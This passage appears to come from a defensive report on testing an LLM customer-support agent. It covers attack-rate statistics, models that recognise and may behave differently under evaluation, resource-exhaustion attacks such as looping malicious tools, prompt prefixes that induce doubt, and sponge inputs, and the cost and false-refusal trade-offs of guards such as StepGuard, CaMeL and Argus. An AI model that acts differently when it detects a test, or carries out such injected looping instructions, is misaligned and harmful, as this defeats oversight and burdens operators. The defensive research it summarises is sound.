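| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 |

The weaknesses were present in every run, so the runs that missed them gave false reassurance. GPT-4o-mini found the SQL injection in 69 of 100 runs. A single run would therefore miss that flaw 31% of the time, and three independent runs would all miss it about 3% of the time. The model also went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences, which suggests that repeated runs explore new routes rather than repeating the first.

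The table does not reliably show which model attacks best. Server errors at Anthropic cut short 39 of the Claude runs, and Erdem had accidentally run Claude with a higher randomness setting than the other models. An early draft of the study counted the server errors as refusals, but in the complete logs no model kept refusing after one reminder that the test was authorised. A harness that recorded the interrupted runs as "inconclusive" would have prevented this miscount.

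Erdem recommends running each combination of attacker and target at least 30 times and reporting the results with a confidence interval. With 30 runs, a measured rate near 50% is still uncertain by about 18 points in either direction. The four attackers are small or older models. A current one would probably miss less, but the retailer would have to repeat its own runs to find out how much less.

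### Models that recognise a test

More trials don't help if the system behaves differently whenever it is being tested. A model that recognised every test ticket and handled it with special care could pass 10,000 trials and still leak files to real attackers. The trials would be far from independent, because every result would depend on the model recognising the test. A hidden trigger causes a similar problem, since the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

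Recognition can also make results look worse. A model that treats everything in its environment as simulated may take risks it would avoid in actual use. In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, some models treated real companies' systems as simulated too.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The result depends partly on the transcripts used, since all the models tended to judge those written by Claude as more like real use.

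Models' written reasoning contains far fewer remarks about being tested than it could. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. A tester who searches the traces for such remarks will therefore probably undercount the cases in which a model recognised the test. However, Anthropic reports significantly more of these remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from its earlier models.

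It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic has seen only modest effects so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with mixed results. When Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the answers. Research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score therefore doesn't prove that a clean result is false, but it can be enough reason to withhold a verdict. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment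 because the model appeared to recognise the test.

The retailer can reduce the problem by writing hostile tickets in the style of real ones, with the usual typing errors, order numbers and irrelevant complaints. It can then show the model a mix of test and real tickets in a separate session and ask which are which. If the model does no better than chance, it probably didn't recognise the tests unprompted. If it identifies most of the test tickets, the retailer should publish the share it identified beside the attack success rate and give more weight to protections that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as the check on email recipients.

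## Testing resistance to resource exhaustion

An attacker can harm the retailer without getting an email past the permission check. A ticket that keeps the support agent working for ten minutes costs money and delays other customers, even if every step is allowed and the final answer is correct. OWASP calls this risk "unbounded consumption". *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches it to uncontrolled resource use and excessive looping, two older entries in the main public catalogue of software weaknesses.

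### Where the time and money go

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model's work on a request into two stages. First the model reads the whole input in one pass, which takes more computation the longer the input is. Then it writes the reply one token at a time, with another pass for each token. The server caches intermediate results for all the earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, so a long reply takes up memory as well as processing time. An agent repeats both stages after each tool call, and the tools may charge fees.

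Requests also compete for processing time. The average number in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. If 60 tickets arrive each minute and take 5 seconds each, the support agent handles an average of 5 at once. If 6 of the 60 are hostile and take 100 seconds each, the average rises to 14.5, of which 10 are hostile. The real number would be higher, because requests that share a processor slow each other down.

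*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that, on one benchmark, Mistral Large wrote an average of 87 tokens per query with a benign tool and 57,255 with a malicious one, 658 times as many. At $10 per million output tokens, roughly the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025, the first query costs less than a tenth of a cent and the second costs 57 cents. A customer who sends ten requests a minute could therefore cost the retailer either 52 cents or $344 an hour. A limit on requests per minute allows both because it doesn't restrict the number of tokens, which determines the bill.

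### From sponge examples to overlong replies

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces these attacks to early work on neural networks, above all *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2021). A sponge example is an input designed to make a network use more energy and take longer to respond, whether or not its answer is right. Some processors save work by skipping calculations with zeros, and a sponge example can leave fewer zeros to skip. Later attacks on translation programs made small changes to the input that delayed the end-of-sentence marker, so the program kept writing until it reached its maximum length.

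A language model ends its reply by generating an end marker, and an attacker can look for text that makes the marker less likely. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, tried this on small models without using their weights. One method starts with random openings of three to seven tokens, keeps those that produce the longest replies, and recombines them. The researchers cut off each reply at four times the length of the model's context window. On Phi-3-mini, 25% of the replies were at least twice as long as the window, compared with 1% for ordinary instructions, but on LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B the openings worked only slightly better than a few random words.

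A second method trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. With replies limited to 16,384 tokens, this attack raised Phi-3-mini's average reply length from 2,687 to 11,061 tokens, and 46% of the replies reached the limit. Llama-2-13B-chat never reached the limit, though its average reply length grew from 369 to 2,055 tokens. All these models are small and have short context windows, so the benchmark can't show how a current commercial model would perform.

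### Prolonged reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so an attacker can lengthen the reasoning instead of the answer. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) search for a 20-token prefix that makes the model begin with a remark expressing doubt. The search also favours prefixes that keep the model's attention on this remark and keep the model's later word choices uncertain. The model then repeatedly reconsiders its steps, in different words each time. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average reply to a school maths question grew from 424 tokens to 13,346.

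That version of the attack uses the model's weights. A black-box version lengthened the replies of the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 240 tokens to 2,860 on the same kind of question. On three harder benchmarks, it made the replies about 2.6 to 3.2 times as long.

Li and colleagues searched for prompts that trigger long replies, using only the length of each reply as feedback. Their program proposes a 20-token prompt, measures the reply and adjusts the next prompt. They tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the full DeepSeek-R1, and capped each reply at 4,096 tokens. The search produced a reply of that length within a budget of 10,000 tokens on four models and 100,000 tokens on the other four. It cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

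These prompts don't transfer well. Prompts made for a small Llama-based model usually drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models, though they worked better on models trained on the same examples. A list of slow prompts made for another model could therefore make the support agent look safer than it is. The retailer can run the adaptive search described earlier on its own agent, using the number of tokens consumed as the score.

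### Uneven loading and repeated tool calls

Many large models are divided into parts called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Providers spread the experts over several processors. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple repetitive input goes mostly to the same few experts, so some processors fall behind while others wait. On servers with eight processors, this raised time to first token, the delay between a request and the first piece of the reply, by 20% to 148%. Capping the reply's length would not prevent this, because the delay comes before the reply begins.

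An attacker can also multiply the number of replies an agent generates. Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker control of a tool that the agent had good reason to use. The tool answered each call with a progress notice and an instruction to call again with a long list, and it returned the real result only at the end. The attack worked and the user still got a correct result in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark. Two safety models that read the whole trace flagged less than 3% of the attacks, probably because the trace contained no harmful content.

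A tool can keep an agent making calls even when its reports are accurate. In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies a tool that correctly reports whether a background job, such as updating a staff directory, has finished, and a prompt that asks the agent to confirm the job is finished before it stops. If other users keep changing the directory, the job stays unfinished and the agent keeps checking. In one test, the number of calls rose from 5 to 200, the limit at which the test ended the run. The agent stopped normally when it had only the tool or only the prompt, so a reviewer who approves the two separately will miss the problem. Testers need to run them together while the data is changing.

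Each call also makes the next one more expensive if its result stays in the context, because the agent reads that result again in every later round. If the support agent starts with 2,000 tokens and each round adds 500, it reads 15,000 tokens of input over 5 rounds and 10.35 million over 200. That is 690 times as much input for 40 times as many rounds, although a provider may charge less for text it has already processed.

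*Persistent Billable State* (2026) recommends limiting tool results before they enter the context. It also reports that the maintainers of a software kit for connecting tools to agents closed a report of the problem because they considered such limits the application's responsibility. For the support agent, that would leave the retailer to set the limits.

### What hostile traffic does to a server

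Miao and colleagues ran their 7-billion-parameter target model on one data-centre processor and sent it 20 requests a minute. When 10% of the requests carried the attack, time to first token rose two- to threefold and throughput fell from about 80 tokens a second to below 60. They then varied the share of attack requests from 1% to 100%. Even 1% caused noticeable fluctuations, and large shares created a backlog that blocked ordinary requests.

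At 10%, though, the delays were still short. In a separate emulated service with the same hostile share, time to first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which no customer would notice, and the cache was only 17% full, so the server was far from failing.

Li and colleagues tested a weaker server, running an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards. They allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens and sent ten hostile prompts a minute. After about 80 prompts the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. In the introduction, they also mention throughput falling to 1% of normal, but on different hardware and at a different request rate from the tests the paper describes in detail. The amount of hostile traffic a service can absorb depends on its spare capacity, so the retailer has to measure how much its own service can handle.

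### A load test for the support agent

According to Zhang and colleagues, this field has no standard test. They propose jointly measuring the model's output, the hardware load and the effect on the service.

The retailer's tester can replay an ordinary hour of tickets on a copy of the system, then repeat it with hostile tickets added, equal to 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the normal traffic. The ordinary tickets should stay the same in every run. Miao and colleagues instead kept the total number of requests constant, so a larger hostile share left fewer ordinary requests to measure. One more run, with extra ordinary tickets in place of the hostile ones, shows how much of the delay comes from higher traffic alone.

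For each run, the tester should record:

- tail delay, such as the time within which 95% of ordinary tickets get a reply
- throughput, in tickets completed per minute
- peak memory use, and whether it falls again after the attack
- cost per ticket, including every round of reading and writing and any charges for tools
- the share of ordinary tickets that still get a correct answer in reasonable time.

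Tail delay matters because typical delay can hide an attack. In the tests by Manu and colleagues on DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the median time to generate a reply was 9.5 seconds for ordinary instructions and 13.9 seconds for the evolved openings, while the 95th-percentile time rose from 105 seconds to 420. The last measure on the list is harm to other users. Zhou and colleagues ran a fixed set of harmless requests alongside their attack, and those requests slowed to about half their usual speed.

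*Clawdrain* (2026) notes that existing tests rarely separate resource use from task completion and correctness. The harness needs to record all three for the hostile tickets too, because the system can make hundreds of unnecessary calls and still answer correctly.

A retailer that rents its model from a provider shouldn't flood that provider's servers. Li and colleagues sent only a limited number of queries to commercial services and ran their stress tests on private machines. The retailer can measure tokens per ticket at low volume, then replace the model with a program that returns text of the same length after a realistic delay. It can then overload its own queues, filters and database without a large bill.

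### Adding caps, quotas and admission control

The tester then repeats the load test with each control switched on. Miao and colleagues did this in their emulated service, where the attacker had 20 accounts and sent 10% of the traffic:

| Control | Requests in progress | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22 ms | 79 |
| Attack without controls | 17.4 | 40 ms | 60 |
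| Cap of 8,192 tokens per reply | 6.2 | 30 ms | 71 |
| Limits on each user's requests and tokens per minute | 16.4 | 43 ms | 56 |
| $5 quota per account, one hostile account | 13.2 | 33 ms | 65 |
| $5 quota per account, attacker rotates accounts | 15.6 | 54 ms | 46 |
| Stopping replies early if they are long or full of doubt | 26.0 | 68 ms | 44 |

The cap on reply length was the most effective of these measures. The attacker sent about 100 requests in 50 minutes, or five per account if spread evenly, so a limit of 20 requests a minute would not have stopped them. At 15,000 tokens per reply, each account would have used 75,000 tokens, below its quota of about 100,000.

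The early-stopping result is strange. Miao and colleagues attribute it to new hostile requests taking up the freed capacity, but requests arrived every two to four seconds whether or not capacity was free. They give no margins of error for these figures, so the retailer should repeat such a test before concluding that early stopping makes matters worse.

A token cap and a request limit together limit the cost. At ten requests a minute, 8,192 tokens per reply and $10 per million tokens, one customer can cost the retailer at most $49 an hour in output, instead of the $344 calculated earlier. For an agent, the cap has to cover the whole task, because otherwise each tool call starts a new reply with a fresh allowance. Such a cap limits the damage but does not prevent the attack. When Zhou and colleagues limited tokens and tool calls per session, the attack usually still worked and used up most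 of what the limits allowed.

The tester should separately check that token generation and tool calls stop when a timeout expires. If the customer's web page times out after a minute but the model keeps generating text, the retailer pays for an answer the customer never receives. An automatic retry then doubles the cost.

Admission control refuses or delays new requests when the system is nearly full. This protects requests already running, but it may turn away legitimate users while hostile requests run to completion. A scheduler can instead make long requests take turns. Li and colleagues let each request generate up to 1,024 tokens before it rejoined the queue, which kept a 70-billion-parameter model available during an attack from a single client. A repeated-phrase detector failed after several tens of hostile prompts. However, the scheduler interrupted long legitimate replies, and Li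 and colleagues warn that several hostile clients could still congest the queue.

### What happens at the limit

A limit can protect the budget and still create a security problem. The tester should therefore push the agent to each limit on purpose and then repeat some of the earlier attacks:

| Limit reached | Possible failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The context is full | The system drops the oldest text, including the rule about private records | Fill a conversation with harmless text, then ask for another customer's case |
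| A filter times out | The message goes through unchecked | Slow the filter down and send a ticket that it normally blocks |
| A task runs out of tokens | The agent has paid a refund but not recorded it, so a second attempt pays again | Stop the task after each tool call and inspect the database |
| The main model's quota is spent | The system switches to a cheaper model that is easier to attack | Run the fixed attack set on the cheaper model |

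An attacker could combine the two kinds of attack by sending tickets that are slow to process until the filter times out, then sending one with a hidden instruction, so the planted ticket about the coffee machine belongs in the load test too. If the permission check still stops every email to an outsider while the server is overloaded, the retailer has some evidence that the check doesn't depend on spare capacity.

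If a filter times out, the system should normally block the message or hold it for review. This lets an attacker stop the service by overloading the filter, but for the support agent a delayed reply is better than a leaked address. The retailer might let unchecked messages through for a harmless function, such as giving shop opening hours.

Reaching a cap can also cut off a reply before the model gives a final answer. This was the main reason the small DeepSeek model's accuracy on harder maths problems fell from 92.5% to 16.4% under the attack by Miao and colleagues, as replies often reached the cap of 16,384 tokens. If an attacker can insert the attack text into a document that the agent retrieves for other customers, those customers may get no answer.

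### Leaving room for long tasks

A low cap on output length stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. On the small server used by Li and colleagues, only a cap of 128 tokens kept the service stable. A cap of 256 still allowed a clear slowdown, and one of 1,024 made almost no difference. But 128 tokens is only about a paragraph, which is too short for many support replies.

Token use alone doesn't distinguish attacks from legitimate requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 2,860 tokens on an easy maths question under attack, but 5,980 on an average computing task with no attack. A single token cap low enough to stop the attack would also cut the computing task short.

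The retailer can instead set a separate cap for each kind of ticket. It could measure how many tokens ordinary tickets of each kind need and set the cap slightly above the highest count. The load test then measures the cost of an attack under those caps and the number of legitimate tickets they cut off. If 1 ticket in 500 exceeds its cap and the agent handles 10,000 a day, 20 customers a day need another route, such as a member of staff. An attacker will probably try to disguise hostile tickets as the kind with the highest cap, so that kind also needs a shared quota, with a reserve for customers with an order on record.

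## Measuring the cost of security controls

A token cap that stops a resource attack also cuts off some long legitimate tickets. Other security controls have similar drawbacks. A filter may block a harmless complaint, a guard that checks every tool call makes the customer wait longer, and strict rules on tools may prevent the agent from doing its job. To measure a control's benefits and drawbacks, the tester runs the same tickets with the control on and off.

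### The paired experiment

The retailer's tester needs four runs for each control. Two use ordinary tickets, one with the control and one without. The other two use the same tickets with attacks added, again with and without the control. The tester keeps the model version, prompts, documents, hardware and arrival rate the same in all four runs.

| Outcome | What the tester measures | Runs |
|---|---|---|
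| Benign utility | Share of ordinary tickets that the agent completes correctly | No attack |
| False refusals | Share of legitimate requests that the model or the control blocks | No attack |
| Utility under attack | Share of attacked tickets where the customer's task still gets done without harmful side effects | Attack |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of the attacker's goals achieved | Attack |
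| Added delay | Extra seconds per ticket, both typical and near the worst | Both |
| Tokens | Everything the agent and its guards read and write | Both |
| Throughput | Tickets completed per minute on the same hardware | Both |

A small difference in set-up can easily outweigh the effect of the control. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe an early run in which encryption appeared to add 16% overhead. The true figure was 2%. Earlier programs had left the processor in an abnormal state, so Asad and Grunseid restarted the machine before every subsequent run.

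The tester should compare results ticket by ticket as well as in total. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports results for a defence that runs several altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote. Out of 300 paired attempts, 43 attacks succeeded only without this defence and 15 succeeded only with it, a net drop of 28, or 9 percentage points. If the defence had no effect, such an uneven split among the 58 changed outcomes would be very unlikely (p = 0.0003).

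Some changes happen by chance. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, repeated an attack on 100 harmful requests with a new random seed. Both runs had 72 successes without a defence and 48 with one, but about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome. The tester should therefore also run one configuration twice to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

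### Checking every tool call

*StepGuard* describes a small guard model of the same name that reads the user's request, the steps so far and the next tool call, and judges the call before it runs. Each check took 599.9 milliseconds. The agent made 4.22 calls per task on average, so checking added about 825 tokens and 2.5 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time of about 35 seconds. A customer waiting for an email would not notice the delay, but checks would add 12 seconds to a task with 20 calls, which might annoy someone in a live chat.

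The table compares StepGuard with two other guards on the same agent, using AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn.

| Guard | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDyn ASR | AgentDyn benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% |

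The retailer can rule out ShieldAgent-THU, because TS-Guard does at least as well in every column and takes only 20 milliseconds longer per call. The choice between TS-Guard and StepGuard is harder, since StepGuard stops more attacks but completes fewer tasks. It depends on how many tickets are hostile and how much each kind of failure costs. StepGuard is the better choice if

$$h \cdot a \cdot L > (1-h) \cdot u \cdot C$$

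Here $h$ is the share of tickets that are hostile, $a$ is the extra reduction in attack success, $L$ is the cost of a successful attack, $u$ is the extra loss of utility and $C$ is the cost of a failed ticket. On AgentDyn, $a$ is 4.5 points and $u$ is 3.3 points. If a successful attack costs 1,000 times as much as a failed ticket, StepGuard is worth choosing when more than about one ticket in 1,360 is hostile. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold is about one in 15.

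The retailer may also set fixed limits before the test, such as a maximum delay of five seconds, and reject any control that exceeds them. The retailer should give little weight to small differences in utility, since one percentage point on AgentDojo is about one task.

Averages can also hide a loss of utility on a single benchmark. Across the two benchmarks, StepGuard cut attack success by 77.3% and utility by 2.8 points, but all of the utility loss came from AgentDyn. In another test, where some users ask the agent for something harmful, StepGuard cut the score for harmful actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. None of these tests used adaptive attacks, so the values of $a$ may be too high.

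### What a point of false refusals buys

Bayoumi and colleagues measured false refusals alongside adaptive attacks on two small open models. Two of their defences change only the prompt. One applies spotlighting to the user's text, and the other, a self-reminder, follows that text with an instruction to decline harmful requests. The layered defence uses both, then has the model review its own reply in a fresh context and sends a refusal instead if the model classifies the reply as harmful.

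The fixed test used one prepared prompt for each of 300 harmful requests. In the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten attempts at each request. The false refusals came from 250 harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary customers would see false refusals less often.

| Model and defence | ASR, fixed | ASR, adaptive | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
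| Qwen2.5-7B, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but ten attempts still defeated it on 45% of the requests to Qwen. On Llama, its lead over the self-reminder could be due to chance. The self-reminder and spotlighting performed about equally well on Llama in the fixed test, but spotlighting failed almost twice as often under adaptive attack, so the fixed test would have misled anyone choosing between them.

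To compare protection with its downside, Bayoumi and colleagues divided the drop in adaptive attack success by the rise in false refusals. On Qwen, attack success fell by 11.7 points for each extra point of false refusals with the self-reminder, 6.3 with spotlighting and 2.9 with the layered defence. They conclude that robustness comes "at a worsening rate", but the pattern does not hold on Llama, where the same calculation gives 2.1, 2.9 and 2.0. The figure of 11.7 is also fragile because it depends on only three extra refusals among 250 requests, and three more would have halved it.

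These ratios compare each defence with no defence. A retailer that already uses spotlighting needs the ratio for moving from spotlighting to the layered defence, which was about 1.6 points gained per additional point of false refusals on both models.

The check on the reply caused only 16 of the layered defence's 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. In the fixed test on Qwen, the prompt changes alone would have left attack success at 18.3%, and the check reduced it to 9.7%. Using the check without the prompt changes might therefore give a better trade-off between protection and false refusals, though the study did not test that combination.

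Another attempt to save money failed. An early version applied the defence only to prompts that a classifier judged risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

### Why refusals can add up faster than protection

An extra control improves security only if it stops attacks that the existing controls miss. Suppose two filters miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks. The share that gets past both is

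$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 the share is 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second filter adds nothing. Legitimate tickets have to pass both filters as well. If each filter wrongly blocks 5% of them and the mistakes never overlap, the retailer turns away 10%.

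Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both effects with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. The attacker knew each safeguard and searched for prompts that would get past it.

| Safeguards in use | Attack success | False refusals, 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| A guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

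Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model did not measurably change attack success but more than tripled false refusals. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

Correlated misses are only part of the explanation, because several safeguards did almost nothing against these attacks. Four of the seven let the model's own reply through on at least 770 of 800 hostile prompts. The guard model's advantage also depended on the attack. A different method with about a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time.

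Testing the safeguards separately would have underestimated the number of false refusals. Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone, but the complete system refused 83. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model generates its reply, which changes what the others check.

The blocking thresholds did not carry over to new requests either. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one detector, which reads the model's internal activity, to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. With it in place, 26% of the harmless test requests went unanswered, compared with 8% without safeguards. The retailer should therefore set its thresholds using its own customers' tickets, including angry ones, and measure false refusals again with every control switched on.

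### Restricting what an agent can do

A developer can limit what hostile text can influence instead of trying to recognise attacks. In the CaMeL defence, one model plans the tool calls from the user's request, and a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two of the other defences, Progent and DRIFT, also restrict the agent. Progent applies permissions to each tool call, while DRIFT plans the calls in advance but allows changes if they are checked.

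| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% | 0.82 million |
| MELON | 57.61% | 17.36% | 0.89% | Not reported |
| Progent | 63.42% | 47.04% | 7.17% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 58.48% | 47.91% | 1.29% | 2.37 million |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 33.39% | 0.00% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% | 3.25 million |

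MELON shows why testers should measure utility under attack. It blocked almost every attack and did reasonably well on ordinary tasks, but users' tasks succeeded only 17% of the time when an attack was present. An attacker can therefore stop such an agent from working even without being able to steal anything from it.

Wen and colleagues' AgentSys gives each tool result to a temporary, isolated worker agent. The worker returns only the fields that the main agent requested in advance, such as a name and an email address, and another model checks any further risky call the worker attempts. Attacks succeeded 8.62% of the time with only the checks and 2.19% with only the isolation, so the isolation matters more. An attacker could still hide an instruction in a permitted field. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% in the banking tasks.

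Wen and colleagues also combine the results into a single score by multiplying benign utility by the share of attacks that fail. AgentSys scores 63.86, the undefended agent 44.06 and CaMeL 29.97. The undefended agent therefore ranks above CaMeL, even though almost a third of attacks succeed against it and none succeed against CaMeL. A retailer whose agent handles private records might reasonably disagree with that ranking, so it should look at utility and attack success separately and apply its own costs to each.

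CaMeL's poor utility here probably has much to do with the model, since a small one may struggle to plan a whole task in advance. CaMeL's developers, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, reported in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% without a defence, a loss of 7 points compared with 34 here. Wen and colleagues also may not have configured their rival's system as well as their own.

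*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a newer model, GPT-5.1, with an agent that runs shell commands. Utility was 77.0%, compared with 98.4% without a defence, and only 54.8% of the attacks failed. The benchmark counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs. It also used a single, very powerful tool, which may suit CaMeL less well than AgentDojo's many narrow ones. CaMeL's 0% on AgentDojo therefore does not guarantee the same result for a different kind of agent.

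### Blocking actions in the operating system

Kashyap and colleagues propose a defence called Argus, which works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can't open a file or a network connection without going through the kernel. Argus uses the user's request to determine which files and addresses the agent may use. It then holds risky operations, such as sending data out or deleting a file, until it has checked them against that list. A language model judges the unclear cases. If an operation isn't allowed, Argus stops only the process that attempted it, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

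| Model | ASR without Argus | ASR with Argus | Ordinary runs with a false alarm | Utility without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.4%; 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100.0%; 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8%; 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%; 97.6% |

With GLM-5.2, Argus raised a false alarm in more than a quarter of ordinary runs, yet utility fell by less than one point. Kashyap and colleagues say the drop was small because the agent could try again. The paper is inconsistent about whether the utility figures come from attacked or ordinary runs, so they may understate the loss for ordinary users.

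Argus was much less effective when the attacker targeted its rules. The benchmark has only six adaptive scenarios, but in those Argus did not reduce attack success for three of the four models. The delay Argus adds is also unclear. Kashyap and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but they measured only the 21.2 milliseconds that Argus takes to start. They did not report how long the agent waits while the language model judges a held operation.

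Argus suits agents that run commands on a computer better than it suits the retailer's support agent. Emails to customers and outsiders probably go through the same mail server, so the network address would be the same for both. The check on email recipients described earlier handles this more directly.

### Encrypted execution

A trusted execution environment protects data from the company that runs the servers. It is a part of the hardware that encrypts a program's memory with keys the cloud provider doesn't have. The hardware also issues a signed record of the software it loaded, so whoever rents the server can check what is running before sending any data. If the retailer rents servers for its model, this can hide customers' tickets from the server's operator. It does nothing against prompt injection, because the model still processes a hostile ticket inside the protected area like any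 other.

Asad and Grunseid measured the loss of throughput on NVIDIA's B200 processors, part of the Blackwell generation. Throughput fell by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 34% to 39% with an unmodified version of SGLang, a common program for serving language models.

Encryption accounts for little of that larger loss. Each instruction to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode, and an inefficient program sends well over a hundred instructions for each step of text generation. SGLang normally copies finished tokens out while the processor works on the next ones, but protected mode makes the processor wait for each copy. Its utilisation fell from 74% to 57% under the heaviest load tested. Grouping the instructions and moving the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss on a single processor.

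Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a low figure. They also report higher losses on eight processors, reaching 5.4% with many simultaneous requests and 14.4% when replies were only 256 tokens long. An agent that mostly writes short tool calls may have a loss closer to 14.4%.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Mozilla researchers Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on the previous generation of hardware. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but they divide the gap by the encrypted run's throughput, while Asad and Grunseid divide by the ordinary run's. Asad and Grunseid's method gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. Time to first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%.

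The newer hardware may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different models, software and loads. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much time each step took, but they cite an earlier H100 study by Zhu and colleagues that identified data transfer between the main processor and the graphics processor as an important source of delay.

An average loss can also understate the effect at busy times. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests with encryption and 40 without. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with encryption and 2.9 seconds without. A retailer that measured the delay only on a quiet afternoon would miss this difference, so it should repeat the comparison at the highest load it expects.

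## Detecting changes in a deployed model

Every result so far describes a system as it was on the day of the test, and the attack success rates may no longer apply once the provider replaces the model, compresses it or moves it to other hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

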